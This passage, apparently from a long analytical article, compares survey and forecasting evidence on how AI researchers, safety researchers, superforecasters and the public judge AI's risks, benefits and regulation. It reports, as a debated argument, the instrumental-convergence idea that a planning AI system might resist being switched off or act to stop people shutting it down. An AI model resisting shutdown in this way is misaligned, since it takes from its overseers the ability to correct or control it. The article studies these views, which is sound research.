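More than half of the 36-point gap could therefore come from the experts' demographics rather than their knowledge. The true share may be smaller, because the three adjustments count part of the same difference twice if, for instance, Asian adults in the public sample were also younger. The sample of Asian adults mainly included English speakers, whose views may differ from those of Asian AI researchers. The calculation also leaves out education, although 86% of the experts had a postgraduate degree. The remaining gap isn't purely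 an effect of knowledge, since people who like AI are more likely to make a career of it.

### 71 predictions in Germany

A German study used a very different method and found a similar difference between experts and the public. In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) analysed answers from 1,100 members of the public (1,110 according to the abstract) and 119 academics who work on AI. Each participant saw a random 15 of 71 short predictions about AI in ten years' time, such as that it "promotes innovation" or "destroys humanity", and rated how likely each one was, how risky to them personally, how useful, and how positive or negative overall.

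The researchers converted each rating to a scale from −100 to +100. The academics' average rating for risk was 19.3, compared with 34.7 for the public. The academics also saw more benefit (15.3 against −5.2). Both groups were negative on average about the 71 predictions as a whole, but the academics were less so (−4.0 against −19.7). These differences are small given how much individual ratings varied.

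Brauner and colleagues then used regressions to estimate how much risk and benefit counted towards people's overall verdicts:

- academics: verdict = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit
- public: verdict = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

When perceived risk rose by 10 points, the public's overall rating of AI fell by 3.6 points, but the academics' fell by only 2.0. The public gave risk about half as much weight as benefit, and the academics gave it about a third as much.

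It would be natural to conclude that academics are more positive about AI because they care less about risk. The equations don't support this. Putting the public's average ratings of risk and benefit into the academics' equation gives

−10.1 − 0.195 × 34.7 + 0.623 × (−5.2) ≈ −20

That is almost exactly the public's actual verdict of −19.7. The academics gave less weight to risk but started from a lower baseline, and the two differences cancel out. Their verdicts were more favourable because they saw less risk and more benefit.

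The academics rated some risks lower than the public did and others higher. They rated self-driving cars (−11.1 against 36.1) and AI deciding on medical treatments (12.8 against 45.9) as much less risky. But they gave higher risk ratings to AI favouring certain groups of people (62.3 against 38.2) and to AI writing news independently (70.2 against 50.3). Only about 25 academics rated each prediction, so gaps of less than about 25 points, such as these two, could be due to chance. The academics also thought it far more likely that AI would favour certain groups (66.7 against 13.0), and that gap is too large to explain this way. They were much more doubtful than the public that AI would destroy humanity within ten years (−76.0 against −19.8).

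The academics are a weaker sample than the American experts. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts, public email addresses and referrals, and most lived in Germany. 78% of the academics were men, and their median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public sample. The overall differences between the academics and the public may therefore partly reflect age and gender, as in the American surveys.

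### Agreement on regulation depends on the question

American experts and the public look almost identical on regulation. 56% of experts and 58% of the public were more concerned that the government won't go far enough. The gap is this small partly because more of the public weren't sure (21% against 16%). Among people who chose a side, 67% of experts and 73% of the public were more concerned that the government won't go far enough.

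Even if experts and the public answered this question identically, they might want different rules, because their answers depend on both what they want and what they expect the government to do. If everyone expects rules with a strictness of 2 out of 10, an expert who wants 4 and a member of the public who wants 8 will both answer that the government won't go far enough.

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults about AI that can feel pleasure and pain or otherwise experience the world. Among the public, 66% agreed that governments should regulate such systems now, compared with 41% of the researchers. Another 40% of the researchers disagreed.

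The researchers were also more likely to oppose a ban (two-thirds did, compared with 41% of the public). They were less likely to agree that developers should never choose to build such systems (17%, compared with 41% of the public).

But few researchers rejected regulation altogether. 78% of them disagreed that governments should never regulate AI with subjective experience, compared with 70% of the public. Many of the researchers who opposed immediate regulation must therefore have accepted that it might be needed at some point. They may have seen little reason to hurry, because their median estimate of the chance that such a system already existed was 1%. But the public's was only 5%, so this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

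These results may not apply to ordinary AI products. Someone could want strict rules for chatbots that give medical advice and see no need for rules on conscious machines. The samples also limit the comparison. Only 6.2% of the invited researchers took part, and they came from several countries, while the public sample was all American. Dreksler and colleagues also couldn't tell whether supporters of regulation wanted to protect humans or the AI systems.

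On training data, researchers seem to want about as much protection for creators as the public does. O'Donovan and colleagues asked 4,260 AI researchers around the world whether companies should need the original creator's permission to train AI on text and images. Among those at universities, 47% said yes, as did 43% of those in industry. In a separate British survey, 37% of the public chose this option, but another 25% didn't know. Excluding people who didn't know, the shares are about 49% for university researchers, 45% for industry researchers and 49% for the public.

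So experts don't consistently want more or less regulation than the public. Experts may want rules similar to those the public wants for harms that already exist, such as companies using people's work without permission, but be less willing to restrict a technology they think is still far off. This explanation would fit all three results, although the surveys used different samples and none was designed to test it.

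### Are AI researchers experts on society?

Comparing experts with the public can make the experts look right and the public look mistaken. O'Donovan and colleagues object to surveys that treat AI researchers as "possessing privileged access to relevant knowledge" about where AI is heading. Knowing how to train a model doesn't qualify someone to predict unemployment or election outcomes. They mainly criticize the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers to estimate the probability of future developments, including human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that such questions hide how uncertain and divided researchers are.

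One survey asked AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Only 3% named existential risk. When the researchers chose from a list of possible harms, their top three matched those of the British public in an earlier survey: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. As in the American surveys, the two groups disagreed more about benefits than about harms. Among the researchers, 9% thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public.

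The 3% figure counts only the researchers who worry most about a catastrophe, not all those who consider one possible. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction might still name misinformation as their top worry because it is already happening. Another 4% gave answers about keeping AI aligned with human values or under control, which are closely related to existential risk.

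In AI Impacts' *FAQ* from October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the survey of AI authors, accepts that researchers' forecasts are probably unreliable but gives two reasons to collect them. First, people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and a survey can show whether that is true. Second, governments can't decide whether to regulate a technology without guessing at its harms and benefits, and relatively well-informed guesses are often better than unstated ones.

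Grace also criticises the rival survey's methods, including its response rate, which she puts at 4%, compared with 15% for her own. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. Both figures are correct, because they emailed 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey and 4,260 (4.3%) were included in the analysis. Grace's figure is more useful for judging how well the results represent AI researchers, because the results don't include people who dropped out.

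The objection and the defence are compatible. A survey of AI researchers is good evidence of what AI researchers think, which is all that Grace's first reason requires. It is much weaker evidence that the public worries too much, a claim the deficit model depends on.

The American results give some support to the objection. Experts were as worried as the public about inaccurate answers and biased decisions, which people who build and study AI are well placed to judge. They were much less worried about jobs and human connection, where technical training is less relevant. Driving doesn't fit this pattern, because experts were far more likely to think that AI already drove better than professional drivers (51% against 19%), and they probably do know more about that. Still, the results are a reason not to attribute the whole gap in worry to public ignorance.

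Researchers also don't agree on who counts as an AI expert. McClain and colleagues included speakers at business and ethics conferences, while Dreksler and colleagues invited authors from leading machine learning conferences and one journal. Of the 119 academics in the German study, 57 called themselves experts or recognised authorities, and the rest said they were well informed or had basic knowledge. A narrow definition makes the objection stronger because it leaves out people who study AI's effects on society.

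AI researchers don't seem to think technical knowledge is enough for every question. Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers and the public whose expertise matters for deciding whether an AI system has subjective experience. Both groups gave high ratings to neuroscientists, psychologists, AI ethics researchers and technical AI researchers.

### Evidence since 2024

Some of the expert figures published in 2026 come from surveys conducted in 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of AI, shows that experts are far more optimistic than the public about AI's effect on medical care, education and jobs. Rossi (2026) points out in *When experts and the public see AI differently* that these figures come from the 2024 Pew surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues published their paper in March 2026, but they surveyed researchers in June and July 2024.

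The *AI Index* also reports that experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public expected 10%. The public's greater worry about jobs therefore doesn't seem to come from expecting AI to spread faster than experts do.

The gap in worry may have narrowed since 2024, and if so, probably because experts changed their minds. The public's general worry has hardly changed, but the survey reported by Sandle suggests that many AI researchers now want to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. That survey didn't ask whether researchers were more concerned than excited, so its result can't be compared directly with the 15% from 2024. A researcher who wants to slow the most advanced systems may still be excited about AI in daily life.

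## AI researchers who know the safety arguments and those who do not

AI experts also disagree about the risk of catastrophe. In Field's survey, those who knew the safety arguments were more worried, but the link was weak, and seven safety researchers could account for nearly all of it.

### Who took part

Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of those emailed had written machine learning papers for NeurIPS, about 100 were PhD students in machine learning, and about 20 were Field's LinkedIn connections. Most of the safety researchers who responded came from ERA:AI, a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey.

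The paper gives the respondents' jobs only as percentages, which are consistent with 57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others. The safety researchers' average answers all match whole numbers divided by seven (1.57 is 11/7, for example), so apparently only seven of them rated the statements about AI risk.

### What the experts knew

Participants rated their familiarity with four machine learning terms and four safety terms on a five-point scale: "Never heard of it", "Heard of it", "Know a little", "Know a fair amount" and "Know it well". The table shows how many chose one of the two lowest answers.

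| Term | Meaning | All experts | Academics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine learning algorithms | Methods by which computers learn from data | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | A standard way to estimate the chance of a yes-or-no outcome | 2% | 0% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent how many variables depend on each other | 41% | 44% |
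| AI alignment problem | How to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of systems with different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The idea that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |

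Instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal, is central to many of the safety arguments. Suppose one AI system has the goal of cutting a hospital's waiting times and another has the goal of winning chess tournaments. More computing power would help with both goals. So would staying switched on, because a system that isn't running can't shorten a queue or win a game. A system that plans well enough might therefore resist being switched off, even without any fear of death.

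The argument applies only to systems that have goals and can plan far enough ahead to foresee obstacles. A program that answers one question and then stops has little to gain from staying on. Developers might also manage to build systems that put shutdown requests ahead of their other goals.

The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share of experts who "had heard of" instrumental convergence, when 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. If 63% had never heard of it or knew only its name, the remaining 16% must have known a little about it. So at least 37% had heard of it, and probably more, since the 63% includes those who knew its name.

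People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Many of the experts barely recognised the term "empirical risk minimisation", even though training a model usually involves it. Similarly, 51% agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, but only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence. At least 14% must therefore have accepted something close to its conclusion while knowing at most its name.

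Researchers seem more familiar with AI safety when asked about the whole field. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 paper on machine learning researchers, only 3% of respondents were "not familiar at all" with AI safety, and 15% were "very familiar". A researcher who has worked on making image classifiers more reliable could reasonably claim to know about AI safety without having read anything about AI systems that resist being switched off.

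### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

To measure beliefs about risk, Field started with 42 interviews that Vael Gates had conducted with AI experts about the case for existential risk. Field used the chatbot Claude to extract the main objections, then turned the most common ones into nine statements. Participants rated each from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

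| Statement (shortened) | Experts who agreed | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that people should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
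| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

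Surveyed experts who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals were also more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn AI off. Field calls this the "AI as a controllable tool" view. These experts also tended to want AGI sooner and to know less about the safety terms. Experts with the opposing view, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", expect AI to develop drives of its own and are concerned about catastrophe.

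These patterns don't divide the experts neatly into two camps. Since 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. That is a reasonable position for someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely but still worth preventing.

The safety researchers differed most from the others on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. Their average was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry. The gap is too large to be due to chance, even with only seven people. But 3 is the neutral answer, so the typical academic was closer to undecided than to dismissive.

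The three groups disagreed far less about whether AI will develop drives for self-preservation, the statement closest to instrumental convergence, than about whether people can always turn AI off. Many academics seem to accept that AI could develop a drive to stay on, but think people could switch it off anyway. If so, explaining instrumental convergence alone may not worry them much, because they doubt that AI could ever overpower the people in charge of it.

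Some of these answers are probably out of date. Field warns that AI researchers' views change quickly, and the belief that AGI is too far away to worry about is especially likely to have weakened as AI has improved.

### Could seven people explain the link?

Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Familiarity therefore accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers.

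Even this could come almost entirely from the safety researchers. Suppose that all seven of them knew the term well, and that familiarity made no difference to anyone else's answers. They made up about 8% of the people who rated the statements. Judging by the published shares, the others scored about 2.9 points lower on familiarity, measured from 0 to 4, and they scored 1.7 points higher on the statement about overstated risks. The standard deviations were about 1.3 for familiarity and 1.2 for the statement. The correlation across the whole sample would then be

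0.08 × 0.92 × 2.9 × (−1.7) / (1.3 × 1.2) ≈ −0.23

This matches the published correlation. Familiarity may still have made a difference among the other experts, but the correlation is not evidence that it did. Field could check by recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers.

The same problem affects another comparison in the paper. Among experts who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. The first group was probably about 20 people, so about three of them agreed. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, because their average of 1.29 is too low. If all seven were in the group, about three of the other 13 agreed, or 23%. That is still lower than 41%, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance.

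### The reading test

Field also tested whether reading about the risks changes experts' minds. The survey software randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts:

- an excerpt from *Of Myths and Moonshine* by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, summarising the fear that AI will pursue goals that don't match human values
- an excerpt from *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* by Bill Joy, a warning that is mostly about other technologies
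- an excerpt from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which describes a vivid scenario in the near future
- a *WIRED* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which doesn't mention AGI or existential risk and served as the comparison

Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was not statistically significant, and the four texts had similar effects. Participants found Russell's text the most convincing. In Travis M.'s experiment with longer descriptions of AI's dangers, concern also rose slightly, but the rise could have been due to chance.

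This is the only part of the survey in which participants were randomly assigned what to read, so it is the most direct test of whether knowledge raises concern. But only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, about 22 for each text. If a typical person's rating moved by about 0.8 points between the two rounds, the margin of error for comparing two texts would be about half a point. A text could therefore have closed more than a quarter of the 1.7-point gap between academics and safety researchers without the test detecting it.

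The test also involved only a few minutes' reading. A safety researcher may have spent years on these arguments, including the replies to common objections. The result suggests that a short excerpt won't make a sceptical academic worried, but a course or a long conversation might have more effect.

### Why unworried researchers may not know the arguments

Field suggests that many sceptics haven't read the safety literature, which would explain why the less familiar experts were less worried. Selection would also explain it. People who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe have a good reason to read about it and to apply for a safety fellowship, and they would probably have been more worried than their colleagues even before they had heard of instrumental convergence.

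Another explanation is that many experts have seen enough of the arguments to decide they aren't worth studying. Similarly, few astronomers could define many terms from astrology, and those who could might well take it more seriously on average. That wouldn't show that astronomers reject astrology because they haven't read enough of it.

Some of the comments on the texts fit this explanation. One participant saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", which suggests they had seen such warnings before. Others objected to specific steps, such as predicting future abilities by extending a trend on a graph. People who know the arguments well can also examine their weak points. In *AI going rogue?*, for example, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) review the unstated assumptions behind the arguments.

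Some AI researchers worry most that claims about AI are exaggerated. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* breaks down the open answers from O'Donovan and colleagues' survey of AI researchers. Hype was the main worry of 5.1%, and another 5.4% were most worried that the public misunderstands AI, compared with 3.4% who named existential risk. But hype can mean exaggerated claims about what AI products can do as well as about AI's dangers, so these answers don't show how many researchers had considered the safety arguments and rejected them.

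Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked 671 AI researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". These researchers attribute worry to a lack of knowledge, as the deficit model does, whereas Field uses a version of that model to explain why some people don't worry. Both explanations could be partly right.

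But most researchers don't dismiss a safety argument when they read a summary of it. Grace and colleagues summarised the argument from the same essay by Russell, that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of the researchers who answered, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems. This could explain why so many of them haven't studied it, since researchers can't keep up with every important problem outside their own specialty.

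Many researchers may never have formed a view. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an implicit sense in the field that things will go well by default and that nothing needs to change without overwhelming evidence. Such researchers are unfamiliar with the arguments, but explaining them might not help much, because they may be waiting for evidence that something has gone wrong. The post is one person's impression, and testing it would require a survey that asks researchers what would change their minds.

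### Larger surveys

The closest thing to a larger version of Field's comparison is in a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, published in full in October 2025. They asked researchers how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The answers ranged from "very little" (such as "I can't remember thinking about this") to "a great deal" ("This has been a particular interest of mine"), according to AI Impacts. People who have thought a lot about the subject are more likely to have come across the safety arguments, although thinking about it isn't the same as knowing them.

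Researchers who had given the subject a lot or a great deal of thought put the chance of human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, at a median of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had given it little or very little thought. This supports Field's finding that the experts who know more are more worried. But Grace and colleagues warn that people may think about the subject because they are already concerned, so selection could explain the difference here too.

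Researchers who had barely thought about the subject still put the chance of extinction at 5%, the same as the median for the whole sample. An estimate that high suggests some concern. If ignorance were the main reason that researchers aren't worried, those who had thought least about the subject should have given much lower estimates.

The difference disappeared on a broader question, in which researchers divided 100% among five possible long-run outcomes of human-level AI. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% whether they had thought about the subject a lot or a little. The median for an extremely good outcome was 15% among those who had thought more and 10% among those who had thought less. Thinking about advanced AI may therefore make researchers expect more extreme outcomes in general, not just worse ones.

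One table in the paper suggests a much stronger link. In it, 71% of researchers who had thought a lot put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. These figures contradict the medians, because if 71% of a group answered above 10%, the group's median must also be above 10%, not 5%.

Researchers with more experience in their field were slightly less concerned. Among all the researchers, 57.8% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 51.4% of those with at least ten years in their current field and 48.0% of those with at least twenty. Samuel Marks described the opposite pattern at Anthropic, where more senior staff were more concerned. Researchers with long experience may have learned that predictions about AI often fail, but age and selection could also explain their lower concern.

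Comparing the surveys over time avoids some of these problems, because it doesn't depend on which researchers choose to read about AI risk. The share of researchers who wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023, and researchers came to see Russell's problem as more important and more difficult. The safety arguments presumably became better known over the same years. Yet their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Wider knowledge of the arguments may have persuaded researchers that the problem deserves more work, but not that a catastrophe is more likely. Other changes, such as the rapid improvement of AI, could also have raised support for safety research.

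## Forecasts of catastrophe by experts, superforecasters and the public

In ordinary polls, the American public is more worried about AI than experts are, but it doesn't always think a disaster is more likely than experts do. In mid-2026, a forecasting panel estimated the chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or costing at least $100 billion before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 35% among members of the public, 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts but aren't necessarily experts on AI.

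Someone who rates themselves "very concerned" about AI may have in mind a likely nuisance, an unlikely horror or a general dislike of where things are going. A probability covers only how likely one event is by a given date and, unlike a worry rating, can turn out to be a poor forecast. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by defining the event precisely, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford adds that waiting is not a wholly satisfactory way to test forecasts of human extinction.

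### How the panel collects forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, has surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 339 experts who took part in the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. The four groups gave similar forecasts of AI progress and its effects, so the inclusion of many people who have never built an AI system may matter less than it seems.

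Most of the superforecasters earned the label by finishing in the top 2% during one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

For the public sample, the institute invited about 2,600 people who had been highly engaged in its earlier online studies, then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people with only a high school education. It weighted the answers to match the US population on age, gender, ethnicity, income, education and party. This doesn't correct for other differences, and people who enjoy long forecasting studies may think about AI differently from other people.

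The experts who took part weren't fully typical of those invited either. Among respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of invitees. This movement tries to direct resources to where they do the most good and includes many people worried about AI catastrophe. When Murphy and colleagues gave these respondents less weight, the overall results of the early surveys hardly changed, but those surveys weren't about catastrophe.

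Participants work harder than in most polls. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. The institute also ties rewards to accuracy through *proper scoring rules*, which give people the best expected score when they report what they really believe. The best-known is the Brier score:

penalty = (forecast − outcome)²

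The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose someone believes an event has a 60% chance. If they forecast 60%, their expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If they exaggerate and forecast 90%, the penalty rises to 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33.

### The 2026 forecasts

In the panel's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, participants estimated the chance of a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills more than a tenth of humanity (more than 800 million people) within five years. The table combines expert medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

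| AI-caused catastrophe by | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | Overall | If AI progress to 2030 is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress would be more dangerous because governments and society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

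Experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, and AI accounts for roughly half of this risk. If AI progress is rapid, they put the chance by 2100 at 15%, and the median expert attributes about two-thirds of the risk to AI. Those who gave AI a larger share argued that it is becoming involved in every other route to catastrophe, such as war or disease. Those who gave it a smaller share thought the other dangers could easily kill hundreds of millions of people without AI.

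The forecasters disagreed a lot, which these medians don't show. On the panel's earlier questions, about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The institute's summary gives catastrophe medians only for experts, so the smaller disaster is the best basis for comparing all three groups. Experts and superforecasters mostly expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Both groups thought that if such an event happened at all, there was a 50% chance of it happening by 2035. For superforecasters, this implies a chance by 2035 of about

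0.70 × 0.50 = 35%

The median member of the public gave the same probability for a period 15 years longer.

One likely reason is that the public expects AI to be less capable. In an earlier survey, the median member of the public expected AI to score 50% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030, while the median expert expected 75%. People who don't expect AI to become very capable have less reason to expect it to run power grids or help with major cyberattacks. Some members of the public may also have overlooked that a single bad accident in 25 years would be enough to count.

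The order was different in the surveys by McClain and colleagues, where a larger share of the public than of the experts thought AI was likely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years. But the surveys didn't define "major harm", so an expert who expects AI to cause an accident that kills 50 people may not have counted that.

Experts' forecasts can vary greatly with the definition of catastrophe. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, participants gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changes. Catastrophic outcomes in that study could include a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The LEAP experts' 0.3% forecast for the same year is for an event at least 800 times as deadly, so the two results may not conflict.

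The institute also asks AI models for forecasts. In September 2026, the median forecast from four leading models was a 6% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, three times the experts' figure. The individual forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

### The 2022 tournament

Superforecasters were much less alarmed than AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament involved 169 people and covered nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, reports the median forecasts for AI:

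| Event caused by AI | AI experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 10% of people die, by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| More than 10% of people die, by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% |
| More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left, by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

These forecasts come from the end of the tournament, after participants had made their own estimates, joined teams, argued and revised. The institute offered prizes for good written arguments. To reward forecasts about 2100 without waiting until then, it used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will say and score well if they are right.

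None of this brought the groups' forecasts close together. The AI experts' median forecast for extinction caused by AI was still about eight times that of the superforecasters. Experts in all fields put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, while superforecasters put it at 1%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

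Many of the superforecasters evidently heard the case for alarm and still gave catastrophe a low probability, which counts against Field's suggestion that sceptics haven't read the safety literature. The superforecasters spent months in a tournament where teams discussed the main safety arguments, including that AI might act first to stop people shutting it down. Other participants replied that killing everyone would be very hard logistically, that millions of people live in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves.

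Part of the gap came from doubts about whether very advanced AI would arrive in time to matter. In a follow-up survey, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, assuming that AGI had arrived by 2070. AGI here meant AI that could cheaply replace human labour, or change the world as much as that would. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, which narrowed the gap from about ninefold to sixfold. When participants instead assumed a year of explosive economic growth by 2070, the experts' median was 3% and the gap was threefold. Only 23 experts answered, and these questions covered extinction from any cause, so the exact ratios don't mean much.

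Selection probably explains some of the gap too. In the tournament, 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Selection may also help explain why AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 12% in 2022, while the LEAP experts put it at only 5% in 2026, after four years of rapid AI progress. The later panel was broader and gave less weight to people with ties to effective altruism, so the two figures don't show that experts became less worried.

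The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The organisers chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap doesn't show how far apart informed people usually are.

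A low probability didn't stop superforecasters from treating AI as a priority. When participants divided an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. This makes sense if they multiplied the probability by the number of deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, a 0.38% chance of near-total extinction amounts to

0.0038 × 8 billion ≈ 30 million expected deaths

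Superforecasters may also have thought that other dangers already received more money. In the survey after the tournament, they divided an imaginary $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks, and they gave more to nuclear war than to AI.

The most alarmed group therefore changes with the question. In 2022, experts gave the higher probabilities that AI would kill a tenth of humanity, while in 2026, superforecasters gave the higher probability that it would kill 50 people. The superforecasters may have become more worried, but they could also have held both views all along, since someone can expect AI to cause a deadly accident sooner or later and still doubt that it could kill hundreds of millions of people.

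### Forecasting skill and knowledge of AI

Human survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence about which group's extinction forecast to believe. The AI experts gave a 97% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by then, and the superforecasters gave 99.62%. Survival would therefore favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 99.62/97, or about 1.03.

The alternative is to compare forecasters' accuracy on questions with earlier deadlines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the groups on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate overall.

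Superforecasters and experts both expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, but the experts' forecasts were more accurate. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

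How much this should count in the experts' favour depends on whether the four results are really separate. On each of them, the experts' probability was between two and four times the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, multiplying the ratios would give

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

The same general improvement in language models caused much of the surprise, so the four results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. If they were independent, they would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better.

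The experts' advantage in forecasting AI may also have come from expecting faster change rather than from knowing more. The same tendency made their forecasts about green technology less accurate. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, experts by more. Superforecasters seem to expect less change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' on hydrogen but less accurate on AI.

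More recent evidence on AI is consistent with this. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including some from LEAP, and concluded that experts had underestimated AI progress, though less than superforecasters and the public had. By September 2026, AI was scoring 94% on FrontierMath, while the median expert had expected 75% by 2030. If experts' forecasts of progress were too low, their risk estimates for rapid progress may be closer to their current views than their overall risk estimates are.

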